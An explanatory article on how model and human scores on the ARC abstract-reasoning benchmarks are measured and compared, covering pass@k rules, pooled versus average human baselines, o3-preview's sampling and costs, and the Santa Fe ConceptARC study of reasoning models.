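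LeGris and colleagues use this column as evidence of competence, meaning whether people can solve the tasks at all. The averages measure performance, meaning how a typical online worker does for the pay on offer. The column is convincing evidence of competence because ordinary people solved 790 of the 800 tasks, so almost none are impossible or hopelessly ambiguous. It is not a fair standard for one model's pass@1 or pass@2, since the model would be competing against the best of about ten people on every task.

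A fairer comparison would also let the model give many answers. Hu and colleagues found the right grid among their model's 300 most common answers 66.3% of the time. Groups of about ten people, with one attempt each, reached 95.8% on the same tasks. In this case, pooling answers raised people's scores far more than the model's.

Hu and colleagues list a "best human" score of 98.0% for the original benchmark. This score came from one real person, although it looks like the same measure. Chollet and colleagues explain that two people attempted the private evaluation tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task.

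The gap between average and pooled scores is just as wide in *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogical reasoning tested on six people per task. People averaged 69% accuracy, while 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. Both figures count answers as correct if the only mistakes were typing errors. Without that allowance, the average would fall by 10.6 points and the pooled figure by only 2.5, because another person's correct answer usually makes up for a typing error.

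### Which human score a model should face

A model's pass@1 is best compared with people's first attempts, since neither has had any feedback. LeGris and colleagues make this comparison in their 2026 paper. They ran two openly available models ten times on each training task and compared the average accuracy with people's first-attempt score of 59.9%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 80.6%, higher than people scored even with three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 72.3%, which is 12 points above people's score after one attempt, level with their score after two, and four points below their 76.2% after three. Comparing the model's pass@1 with the better-known 76.2% would wrongly suggest that people were ahead.

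The human score after two attempts is the closest comparison for a model that submits two answers. The match isn't perfect, because people had feedback between attempts, but a model can choose its second answer on the assumption that the first was wrong. The 67–70% figure for two people is less suitable because it combines the abilities of two solvers, while the model's score reflects only one.

Hu and colleagues correctly compared two-attempt scores for their system and for people. The system, which combined several versions of their image model, scored 60.4%, and they reported that it had closed the gap with average human performance (60.2%). Their single model leads people by two points with one attempt (49.8% to 47.8%) but trails by almost six with two (54.5% to 60.2%), because people gain 12.4 points from the second attempt and the model gains 4.7. However, both gaps between the model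 and people are smaller than the uncertainty that dropouts create in the human scores, so the data don't establish which was better with either one or two attempts.

In *Fast and flexible* (2021), Johnson, Vong and colleagues tested 95 people on 40 training tasks and found that they solved 83.8% within three attempts. According to Mitchell's post, this became the usual rough estimate of human performance and had some connection to the 85% that ARC Prize required for its 2024 grand prize. The organisers said they chose 85% because it was high enough to count the benchmark as solved while allowing for its imperfections. The 83.8% figure was too high as a human standard for the contest because it allowed three attempts, more than the contest did, and came from the easier training set, restricted to tasks with small output grids. On the full evaluation set, H-ARC participants solved 64.2% within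 three attempts and 60.2% within two.

The choice of participants can affect scores almost as much as the number of attempts. Before their online study, Ahn and colleagues gave the same 75 tasks to 40 people recruited through a university job board. These participants received $30 and worked under supervision on a video call. They solved 89.5% within three attempts, compared with 80.1% for the online participants, who received $5 plus a small bonus for each correct answer. This nine-point difference is more than twice the gain from the third attempt.

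Low effort probably explains part of the online score. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts at the same H-ARC tasks and finds that people spent slightly less time on the failed attempts. Reasoning models wrote much longer chains of reasoning when they failed. The human difference is small, but it is consistent with some people giving up on tasks they might have solved.

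Stronger models score higher than people on the training tasks, whichever of these averages is used. *PotARCin* gives single-answer accuracies of 84% to 89% for three 2026 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all above the 76.2% that people reached with three attempts. But the tasks and their solutions have been public since 2019, so the models may have seen them in training, while the H-ARC participants were probably seeing them for the first time.

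## OpenAI's o3-preview: many samples behind two answers

In December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced that a new reasoning model, o3, had scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private tasks of the original ARC benchmark, and 87.5% with much more computing power. The best score for OpenAI's previous model, o1, was about 32%, or about 50% for its more expensive "pro" version. The o3 tested here is now called o3-preview, because the o3 that OpenAI released four months later was a different model.

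Both scores are pass@2, but o3-preview generated 6 samples per task for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher.

### The two settings

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for the semi-private tasks and for the 400 public evaluation tasks. OpenAI chose the two sample sizes. The last column below shows the total number of tokens divided by the number of samples. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

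| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 56,000 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 56,000 |
| Public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,000 |
| Public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,000 |

On the semi-private set, the samples were equally long at both settings. The larger setting used about 172 times as much computing power, so the increase seems to have gone into more samples rather than longer reasoning. Many samples must have run in parallel, because the time per task rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes. On the public set, the samples at the larger setting were only half as long, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

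Both settings used the same model, tasks and number of submitted answers, so the 11.8-point difference on the semi-private set is a fairly good measure of how much the extra samples helped. The gain was about 1.6 points per doubling of the number of samples. ARC Prize published no score for fewer than six samples, so o3-preview's pass@1 is unknown.

In *ARC-AGI-2 + ARC Prize 2025 is Live!*, ARC Prize (2025) compares the 75.7% with an average human score of 64.2% and labels both pass@2. But 64.2% is H-ARC's average for three attempts, and its average for two is 60.2%.

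### What the samples cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 at the time of the test, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the number of tokens and the price of another OpenAI model. It later twice changed which model's price it used.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 (o1) | $20 | about $3,400 |
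| March 2025 | $600 (o1-pro) | $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $26 | $4,560 |

At first, ARC Prize withheld the cost of the 1,024-sample test. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, multiplied the published $6,677 for the 400 public tasks by 172 and got about $1.1 million. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gives an early estimate of $3,400 per task and a later one of up to $30,000. The $34,000 in the table is the number of tokens multiplied by the o1-pro price. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, put the costs at $200 and $20,000 per task. The second figure is 100 times the first rather than 172 times, and they do not explain the difference.

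The price also determined whether a test qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which limited entrants to spending $10,000 on 500 tasks. At the o1 price, the six-sample test on both task sets cost about $8,700 and qualified. It would have cost about $87,000 at the o1-pro price and $11,600 at the o3-pro price, both over the limit. The 1,024-sample test was far over the limit at every price.

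ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. Ord (2025) calculated that, at the larger setting, o3-preview wrote about 43 million words per task, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to solve puzzles that Ord's ten-year-old child could solve in about four minutes. Ord calls the 1,024 samples "attempts", but o3-preview could submit only two answers.

### What is known about the selection

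ARC Prize released the prompt, attempts and results from the high-compute test, but its report does not explain how o3-preview turned 6 or 1,024 samples into two answers. Chollet suggested that the model searches through possible chains of reasoning, guided by a second model that evaluates them, but he called this speculation.

*OpenAI's o3* (2024), an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that o3-preview's answers were more likely chosen by majority vote. OpenAI's charts for o1 had shown one score for a single sample and another for the most common answer among 64 samples. The research firm SemiAnalysis had also reported that o1-pro chose its answers by voting. The Interconnects article originally described o3-preview's result with the "pass@" notation and later corrected this to "consensus", because pass@1,024 would count a task as solved if any of the 1,024 samples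 was right.

The token count supports the claim that o3-preview drew many samples per task. At the larger setting, it used 57 million tokens per task, which is far too many for a single chain of reasoning. Divided among 1,024 samples, that is about 56,000 tokens each, which is plausible. Voting is the simplest explanation for how the final answers were chosen, but the published figures don't establish it, because the token count would be much the same if a second model had picked the best of the finished samples.

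### From many samples to two answers

Voting is easy to apply to ARC because each answer is an exact grid. The system runs the model many times and submits the two most common output grids. This works well when correct samples match and wrong ones differ from each other.

More samples make the vote more reliable. Suppose a model produces the right grid 10% of the time and a different wrong grid each time it fails. With six samples, the right grid appears at least once in 47% of cases, but often only once, and the system then has to choose its two submissions at random from six different grids. Overall, it submits the right grid about 23% of the time, little better than the 19% for two independent runs. With 1,024 samples, the right grid appears about 100 times and the system is almost certain to submit it. If o3-preview used voting, tasks like this could account for much of the gain from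 75.7% to 87.5%.

A system can also have the model write programs instead of grids. It can then run each program on the example inputs, whose correct outputs are given, and discard the programs that fail. A chain of reasoning in ordinary language can't be checked this way, which is why Chollet thought o3-preview needed a second model to evaluate its reasoning.

*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) explains how the GPT-4o system that LeGris and colleagues compared with people combines program checking with a vote. The system chooses from about 8,000 programs per task, including about 3,000 revisions of 12 promising early ones. It skips the revisions if at least 32 programs already fit all the examples. Each program that fits produces a grid for the test input, and the system submits the most common grids. If there are too few different grids, it fills the remaining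 submissions by a vote among all the programs, giving more weight to those that came closer to fitting the examples. It also rejects any grid identical to the test input, since no task in the original benchmark has such an answer.

On 100 public evaluation tasks, this system scored 50% with three submitted answers and 48% with two. Extra samples had a larger effect than the third answer, with each doubling of the number of programs adding about three points. The revision step raised the score from 37% to 50%, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without it would take about 100,000 programs per task. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about five points, so the exact gains are uncertain.

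The number of submitted answers also reveals little about how Jeremy Berman's system worked. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 programs per task, tested them on the examples and based new programs on the best ones. It scored 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% by itself.

Voting fails when many samples make the same mistake. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system in which language models judge candidate answers by reading the full reasoning behind each one. On one task, 12 candidates gave the same wrong grid, 8 gave another wrong grid, and only 1 was right. Majority voting would have selected the two wrong grids, but the judges picked the right one. Across the benchmark, judging solved seven more test inputs than majority voting,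 and in all seven the right answer was in the minority.

### Between one run and any sample

In this invented example, a model produces six samples on each of five tasks, and the system submits the two most common grids.

| Task | Right grid | First wrong grid | Second wrong grid | Right grid submitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
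| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | No |

Eleven of the 30 samples are right, so the model's average accuracy on one run is 37%. The system solves three of the five tasks, or 60%. Four of the tasks have at least one right sample, so perfect selection would score 80%.

The counting estimate for two independent runs averages 55%, fairly close to the system's 60%, but the two procedures succeed on different tasks. Two independent runs would solve task 3 only 60% of the time and task 4 a third of the time, whereas the vote always solves task 3 and never solves task 4.

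A system that only selects from its samples can't submit a grid it never generated, so its score can't exceed the share of tasks with at least one correct sample. Its score is usually at least as high as the accuracy of a single run, but if most tasks were like task 4, voting would score lower than a single run.

By the same reasoning, if o3-preview only selected its answers from its six samples, those samples must have included a correct answer on at least about 76% of the semi-private tasks. Its single-run accuracy was probably below 75.7%, but the published scores do not show by how much.

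### The released o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On the same 100 semi-private tasks, it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). These settings control how much the model reasons before it answers.

At the medium setting, o3 returned answers for only 93 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Leaving them out would raise the score to about 57%. At the high setting, o3 returned answers for only 37 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard because o3 had returned too few answers. The 82% probably overstates the model's ability, because o3 tended to finish easier tasks first. If the 63 missing tasks counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%.

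The medium score is almost 23 points below o3-preview's score with six samples. Sampling is not the only possible cause, because OpenAI told ARC Prize about several other changes. The released o3 was a different model and had less computing power available for each answer. It could process images, while o3-preview handled only text. OpenAI had also tuned it for chat and other products, which may have changed its strengths and weaknesses.

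The training data differed too. OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC's public training tasks, which ARC Prize provides for that purpose. OpenAI did not train the released o3 directly on ARC, although that model had probably seen some of the tasks elsewhere because they are public. ARC Prize did not have a version of o3-preview without the ARC training, so nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of that training from the effect of taking six samples.

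Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) makes a similar objection to comparisons between o3-preview and o1. Even at its smaller setting, o3-preview used more than ten times as much computing power as o1 at its low setting. The article argues that OpenAI should have tested the models at overlapping costs to show how much of the improvement came from a better model.

It is also unclear how many samples the released o3 used. ARC Prize noted that models known to use a single chain of reasoning tended to score no more than about 30% on these tasks, and speculated that o3 might use a more advanced form of sampling. If a company's software generates several samples before it returns an answer, an outside tester sees only one run.

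### Whether pass@2 means two independent runs

Beger and colleagues describe ARC Prize's pass@2 as two independent runs. This is accurate for a system that runs a model twice and submits both answers, but the contest rule allows a system to produce its two outputs by any method.

*ArcMemo* (2025), which gives a language model a memory of ideas from earlier puzzles, also treats the official measure as two separate runs. It runs the model three times, scores each possible pair of runs, and averages the scores. This is a sound estimate of pass@2 in the strict sense, but a contest entrant with the same three runs could compare the answers and choose which two to submit.

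Other researchers use the notation for a selected set of answers rather than independent runs. *CodeIt* (2024), a system that learns to write programs for ARC tasks, reports pass@3 for the three programs that do best on the example pairs, with ties going to the shorter program.

ARC Prize's reasons for allowing two answers also fit the broader rule better. ARC Prize explains that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need two guesses, and that a second guess also allows for accidental ambiguity or mistakes in the dataset. Suppose a task has two reasonable interpretations and a model chooses the correct one 20% of the time. Two independent runs would succeed 36% of the time, while a system that submits one grid for each interpretation would always succeed. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* describes a real case where the candidate solutions differed on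 what happens at the edge of the grid, and the judge submitted one answer for each possibility.

Two full runs may not fit within the computing limits of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Entrants have four graphics processors for 12 hours to solve 240 hidden tasks, which contain about 340 test inputs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that the open model Qwen3.8-27B could generate about 62,000 tokens per test input in that time, which is enough for one long run on each input but not for a second of the same length.

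The clearest counterexample is a small model from the company Pathway that gives the same output every time it receives the same request. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) describe it in *BDH-CQ*. It produces up to two ranked answers for each test input. When they repeated the test on the 400 public evaluation tasks, the output was identical for all 419 test inputs. The model solved 97 tasks (24.25%) with its first answer and 118 (29.5%) counting both answers. Engdahl and colleagues caution that its pass@2 does not represent two independently sampled attempts for every input. In one of their tests on ConceptARC, the model returned only one answer for 75 of the 480 test inputs, and all 75 were right.

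A second run of this system would repeat the first, so counting only its first answer each time would still give 24.25%. The system solved all 21 extra tasks with its second-ranked answer.

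## ARC-AGI-2: two attempts, and a human score built from a panel

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, it kept the limit of two answers per test input. It allows the second answer to account for ambiguous puzzles and possible mistakes in the dataset, not for the randomness of language models.

### A task with two reasonable answers

Hu and colleagues describe an ARC task in which the examples don't show whether a line has to go through a box or only touch it. The invented task below has the same ambiguity. The 1s form a line, the 5s are boxes, and some boxes turn into 3s.

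| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 1 5 1 / 0 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 0 | 1 1 3 1 / 0 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 0 / 1 5 1 1 | 0 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 0 / 1 3 1 1 |
| Test | 1 5 1 1 / 0 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 0 | ? |

In both examples, the box inside the line changes colour and the box two rows away does not. The line may recolour every box it passes through, or every box it touches. In the test, one box is inside the line and the other is directly below it. The first rule leaves the lower box unchanged and gives 1 3 1 1 / 0 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 0. The second recolours it and gives 1 3 1 1 / 0 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 0.

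A solver who finds both rules but can submit only one answer must guess, and will be wrong half the time. If 6 of a benchmark's 120 tasks were like this, even a perfect solver would average only 97.5% at pass@1. Pass@1 also can't distinguish this solver from one who finds only one of the rules, because each has an even chance of being right. If two answers are allowed, the solver who found both rules can submit both and is certain to get the task right.

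A second answer helps less with mistakes in the dataset. It helps if a wrongly coloured cell in an example makes two rules plausible. But if the stored solution is wrong, a second answer helps only a solver who guesses the error.

Few tasks seem to need a second answer because of ambiguity. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, said in a 2024 interview (The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*) that a very small percentage of the puzzles are intentionally ambiguous. Most of the roughly 12 points that people gained from a second attempt in H-ARC must therefore have come from something else. Knoop also described people testing one reading of an ambiguous puzzle and using the result to decide what to do next. Contest systems get no such feedback, so they have to recognise the ambiguity before they submit anything.

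The number of attempts fell from three to two before ARC-AGI-2. The 2020 Kaggle contest allowed three, while *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that allowed two per test input. ARC Prize does not appear to have published a reason for the change. The organisers may have chosen two because it is the smallest number that covers a task with two possible interpretations.

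### Testing people in San Diego

ARC Prize had scores from only two people for the original benchmark's hidden tasks. It tested the candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 on members of the public in San Diego. Chollet and colleagues report that 407 people took part in 515 sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each task they solved.

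ARC Prize kept a candidate task only if at least two people solved it within two attempts, and dropped the rest as too hard. It chose the two-attempt limit to match the one for AI systems. It then sorted tasks into three evaluation sets of 120 (public, semi-private and private). Average human accuracy differed by no more than about one percentage point between the sets. Tasks that most people found easy went into a separate training set, which also includes some tasks that ARC Prize did not fully test on people.

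Chollet and colleagues mention people going back to tasks they had previously failed, so participants probably learned whether their answers were right. If so, these were attempts with feedback, as in H-ARC.

The number of people who tried each task is less clear. Chollet and colleagues put the average at about nine or ten for 1,417 candidate tasks, while their paper gives a range of 2 to 10 for the tasks that made it into the benchmark. The paper also reports 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, since some tasks have more than one test input. That is 9.5 attempts per task, but only 7.3 per test input. The "nine or ten" may therefore count a person twice on a task with two test inputs, in which case about seven people tried the typical task.

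### How an average of 60% becomes 100%

At launch, ARC Prize published two human scores for ARC-AGI-2, 100% for a "human panel" of at least two people and 60% for the average participant. It labelled both pass@2.

The scores can differ this much because the panel gets credit for a task when any two of its members solve it. Suppose ten people try a task and each has the same chance of solving it within two attempts. The table shows how often at least two of them would succeed.

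| One person's chance | Chance that at least two of ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 40% | 95% |
| 60% | 99.8% |

If every task were as hard as the average one, a panel of ten would solve nearly all of them. Real benchmarks also include harder tasks that a panel sometimes fails, but ARC Prize removed the tasks its panel failed, so the panel score on the rest had to be 100%. A chart in the paper appears to show more than 300 candidate tasks that fewer than two people solved. If those belong to the pool of 1,417, the panel scored at most about 79% on everything tested.

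Luck also affects which tasks are kept. A task that only one person in ten can solve still has about a one-in-four chance of being included. ARC Prize had a related problem with ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize revised the human baseline because the "2nd best human" standard allowed luck to influence the result.

A panel of ten people with two attempts each can submit up to 20 answers for a test input, or about 14 if the panel has seven, while a model submits two. To put a model through the same procedure, an evaluator would run it ten times, let it submit two answers each time, and give credit if at least two runs succeeded. This would probably still favour people, and ten different models would be a closer match, because runs of the same model tend to have the same weaknesses.

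The panel also cost more than the $17 per task that ARC Prize listed beside both human scores at launch. That figure was based on the session fees and the $5 bonuses, but ARC Prize had to pay a whole group to find out whether two people could solve a task. The 515 sessions cost $115 to $150 each, or between $59,000 and $77,000 in fees. Spread over 1,417 candidate tasks, that is $42 to $55 per task before bonuses. The $17 is a reasonable price for one person's work, so it belongs beside the 60% score.

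### The case against the 100% figure

A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed*, calls ARC Prize's leaderboard misleading because it shows a model's score beside the panel's 100%. Readers may mistake that figure for the score of one person or of people in general. Hu and colleagues did so when they listed 100% on ARC-AGI-2 in a row labelled "best human", although no individual is known to have achieved it.

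The post also objects that the new figure looks comparable to the 98% given for the original benchmark. It takes the 98% to be the score of one of the two people who attempted all 100 private tasks. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task, so there were 95 tasks that both solved. A panel score that counted only tasks solved by at least two people would therefore have been 95%.

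The 98% may have a different origin, however. According to a note under ARC Prize's launch table, the human panel's scores for the original benchmark came from the public tasks, which those two people did not take. H-ARC's pooled score on the public evaluation tasks was 97.8% with two attempts. If that is the source, the 98% is also a group score, but it counted a task as solved if just one person solved it. Either way, ARC Prize used different standards for the two benchmarks in the same row of the table.

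Another objection concerns what counted as solving a task. ARC Prize's announcements state that each task was solved by at least two people. But according to the paper by Chollet and colleagues, a task passed the first screening if at least two people solved "one or more sub-pairs", meaning one or more of its test inputs. About a third of the tested tasks had more than one test input. A task with two test inputs could therefore pass even if nobody solved one of them. A model that solved only one of the two would get half credit or none, depending on the scoring rule.

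This objection is correct about the screening rule, but it may not apply to the finished benchmark. Chollet and colleagues add that two independent testers later "completed" every task in the three evaluation sets. The wording leaves some doubt about what "completed" means, but if both testers got every test input right, the final check was stricter than the screening and the 100% holds for whole tasks.

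The LessWrong post proposes replacing the 100% human score with an average for the semi-private tasks, on which ARC Prize tests models. It first estimated this average at about 48% and later at about 53%. The later estimate divides the number of people who solved a typical semi-private task, about 4.8 according to the paper's chart, by the nine or ten who supposedly tried it. The number who tried is uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 7.3 people tried each task on average, 4.8 successes would be 66%.

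### Why the average was so low

If the tasks are meant to be easy for people, an average of 60% needs explaining. Commentators say ARC Prize believes that many participants lacked motivation and gave up on tasks they could have solved. That argument is not in the launch post, and the pay seems to count against it. Chollet and colleagues report that successful solutions took a median of 2.2 minutes, so someone who kept up that pace would earn about $136 an hour in bonuses.

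But the same pay scheme could encourage people to give up on particular tasks. Participants had 90 minutes rather than a fixed number of tasks, and a hard task paid no more than an easy one, so someone who wanted to earn as much as possible would abandon a difficult task quickly and look for an easier one. People who were stuck don't seem to have kept trying for long, since the median time for all attempts, including failures, was 2.3 minutes, barely longer than for successes alone.

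*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an average of about 300 seconds per ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with about 30 for the original benchmark. The earlier paper's ARC-AGI-2 average of 2.7 minutes is more plausible, because the 300-second figure is hard to reconcile with the San Diego data. An average session there covered about 26 test inputs, or roughly 20 tasks, which at five minutes each would have taken longer than the session lasted.

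The way Chollet and colleagues counted attempts also lowers the average. They count an attempt whenever someone views a task for more than five seconds, even without submitting an answer. By this definition, people solved 8,277 of the 13,405 test inputs they attempted, or 62%. Someone who looked at a task for ten seconds and skipped it counts as failing it. If a tenth of the attempts were skips like this, leaving them out would raise the success rate to 69%. A model's unanswered tasks also count as failures, but a model gains nothing by skipping a task to save time for easier ones.

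Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation. The LessWrong post suggests that some tasks may have two or three valid answers, so that even an ideal solver would average 50% or less on them. That would be true with one attempt, but with two, an ideal solver would always solve a task with two valid answers and would solve a task with three about 67% of the time. Ordinary participants might not think of a second reading, but if they learned that their first answer was wrong, they had a reason to look for one.

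### Where a model at 70% stands

A model that scored 70% on the semi-private tasks with two answers per test input would rank above or below people depending on which published human figure it was compared with.

| Human baseline | Score | Model at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong estimate for the semi-private tasks | about 53% | 17 points above |
| Average participant, as published at launch | 60% | 10 points above |
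| All attempts at the final tasks, pooled | 66% | 4 points above |
| Average success rate per task | 75% | 5 points below |
| ARC Prize's forecast for a smart person | over 95% | at least 25 points below |
| Panel | 100% | 30 points below |

The model scores above the human average of 60% but far below the panel's 100%, and ARC Prize allowed two attempts in both cases. Matching the number of attempts therefore doesn't show whether the model outperforms people, because the two human scores combine different numbers of people's results.

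The paper's 66% and 75% differ because they weight the tasks differently. Suppose ten people try one task and four solve it, while two people try another and both solve it. Pooling the attempts gives 6 out of 12, or 50%. Averaging the two tasks' success rates gives 70%, because the easy task counts as much as the hard one even though fewer people tried it. The first version of the paper by Chollet and colleagues described the 66% as the share of tasks that the average test-taker solved, which is a third way of averaging. The 2026 version describes it as the share of all attempted test inputs that people solved.

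Averaging by task is closest to how models are scored, since a model tries every task and each has the same weight. The 75% average would therefore be the fairest of these baselines if it covered the same tasks as the model's score, but it appears to cover the whole benchmark, including tasks that ARC Prize put in the training set because most people found them easy. The average for the semi-private tasks is probably lower, between about a half and two thirds on the available estimates, so a model that scores 70% on them would be ahead of the average participant.

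A model can beat the average participant without matching a capable person who tries hard on every task. In December 2024, before most of the testing, ARC Prize predicted that a smart person would score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 without training. The San Diego study could not test this prediction because no participant came close to attempting a full evaluation set in one session. At 26 test inputs per session, one person would need six or seven sessions to finish the roughly 170 inputs in a set of 120 tasks.

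The panel's 100%, like H-ARC's "human best" column, is evidence that people can solve the tasks, not a measure of how well one person does. ARC Prize has also pooled machine results to learn about the tasks. The 2020 Kaggle teams had a combined score of 49%, and ARC Prize took this as a sign that many of the hidden tasks could be solved by brute-force search. When it built ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets, it left out tasks that those teams had solved.

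## The Santa Fe study of reasoning models: one attempt for lack of resources

In 2023, the Santa Fe Institute researchers who built ConceptARC gave people and programs three guesses at each test input. When members of the group tested the reasoning models of 2025 on the same benchmark, they counted only one guess (pass@1) for both models and people "due to resource constraints". Their paper, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2026), lists this among the study's limitations. It has also circulated as *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. An early workshop version, *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, covered only OpenAI's o3.

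The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a model that produces the right grid has found the rule the puzzle's designer intended, so they asked each model to describe the rule as well as produce the output grid. The number of attempts was a side issue, but it probably determines whether o3 ranks above or below people.

The study focuses on o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. It also covers o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and three models that don't reason at length before answering. Each model received ConceptARC's 480 test inputs in separate prompts, as rows of digits or as images, and usually both with and without permission to run Python code. The researchers ran o3 and o4-mini at low and medium reasoning effort, and gave Claude and Gemini a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens, roughly the same as medium effort.

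All the reasoning models ran at temperature 1 because some of them allow no other setting, so a second run could easily have given a different answer, unlike a second run of GPT-4 at temperature 0 in the 2023 study.

The researchers did not test any new people. They used unpublished records of first attempts from the 2023 study.

### Where the resources went

Beger and colleagues had to read each rule themselves, whereas a program can check a grid. They called a rule "correct-intended" if it captured the designer's idea, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. One team member classified each rule and another reviewed the decision. The team discussed disagreements until it reached consensus.

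They did this for 12 combinations of model and setting, eight for o3 and two each for Claude and Gemini. Each combination had 480 test inputs, for a total of 5,760 rules. They also classified about 2,460 rules written by people. They do not report how long the work took. If each reading took one minute, two readers would need a combined 192 hours for the models' rules, or nearly five working weeks, not counting any discussion. Three runs in each setting would produce 17,280 rules and take 576 hours, or more than 14 weeks.

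This labour may have limited the number of attempts, but Beger and colleagues do not specify which resource was short. They say they left other settings unlabelled partly because the team's resources were limited and partly because the models had low accuracy in those settings. Their accuracy tables cover 32 combinations of model and setting, and they labelled the rules in just over a third of them.

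Labour doesn't fully explain the choice, because the researchers could have scored the grids from three runs and labelled the rules from only one. They would have needed few extra requests, since a test input that a model has already solved counts as solved at any higher k. On text input without Python, o3, Claude and Gemini failed 464 test inputs between them. Running those up to twice more would have given pass@3 for all three models with at most 928 further requests, compared with the 15,360 behind the accuracy tables. The cost of the requests is therefore unlikely to have ruled out pass@3 for these models. More plausibly, the researchers wanted a labelled rule for every answer they counted, which would have added labelling work to each extra run.

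A later study that involved no such labelling used more runs. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), including Beger and Yi, generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test inputs each and ran eight reasoning models three times on all of them, for a total of 384,000 answers. This fits the labour explanation, but it is weak evidence, because the team used models that anyone can download and so also avoided the companies' charges. They averaged the three runs, which gives a more precise pass@1, instead of counting the best of the three, which would have given pass@3.

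Beger and colleagues counted only one attempt for people, but lack of resources can't explain why. Participants had already made up to three attempts at each test input in 2023, and including the later attempts would have added at most about 750 human rules to label. The researchers must therefore have chosen the first attempts to match the models' single run.

### One attempt: o3 four points ahead

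The table gives the share of test inputs each model solved in one run at medium effort, or with the 16,000-token budget.

| Model | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| o4-mini | 70.8% | 77.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People, who saw coloured grids, solved 73% on the first attempt. Given text instead, o3 scored about four points higher, a difference of 20 of the 480 test inputs. At low reasoning effort o3 scored 68.3%, so its lead depended on the effort setting.

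People were far ahead of every model on images, and extra attempts would not have changed that. With an average accuracy of 29.2%, o3 could have an expected pass@3 of at most 1 − 0.708³, or 64.5%, which is still below people's accuracy on their first attempts. It would reach that limit only if every test input were equally hard for it.

On text, o3's lead also varied by concept. With Python available, o3 beat people's first attempts on at least ten of the 16 concepts. Its largest leads were on "above and below" (90% against people's 69%) and "count" (80% against 61%), and it did worst on "clean up" (47% against 89%). Beger and colleagues note that counting tasks often need only a single short row or column as the answer, while "clean up" tasks require reproducing most of a large grid.

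People gained the most from further attempts on the concept "count", where their score rose from 61% to the 88% that Moskvichev and colleagues reported for three guesses. On "clean up", it rose only from 89% to 97%. Some people may have understood the counting rule but miscounted by one, a mistake that is easy to fix once the software rejects the answer.

The researchers also found that one of the benchmark's 160 tasks has a misplaced cell in an example, the kind of error that ARC Prize cites as a reason for allowing two answers. When given the task as text and without Python, o3, Claude and Gemini failed all three of its test inputs. Leaving the task out raises each model's score by about half a percentage point, so errors of this kind explain little of the difference between one attempt and several.

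### Three runs on 48 test inputs

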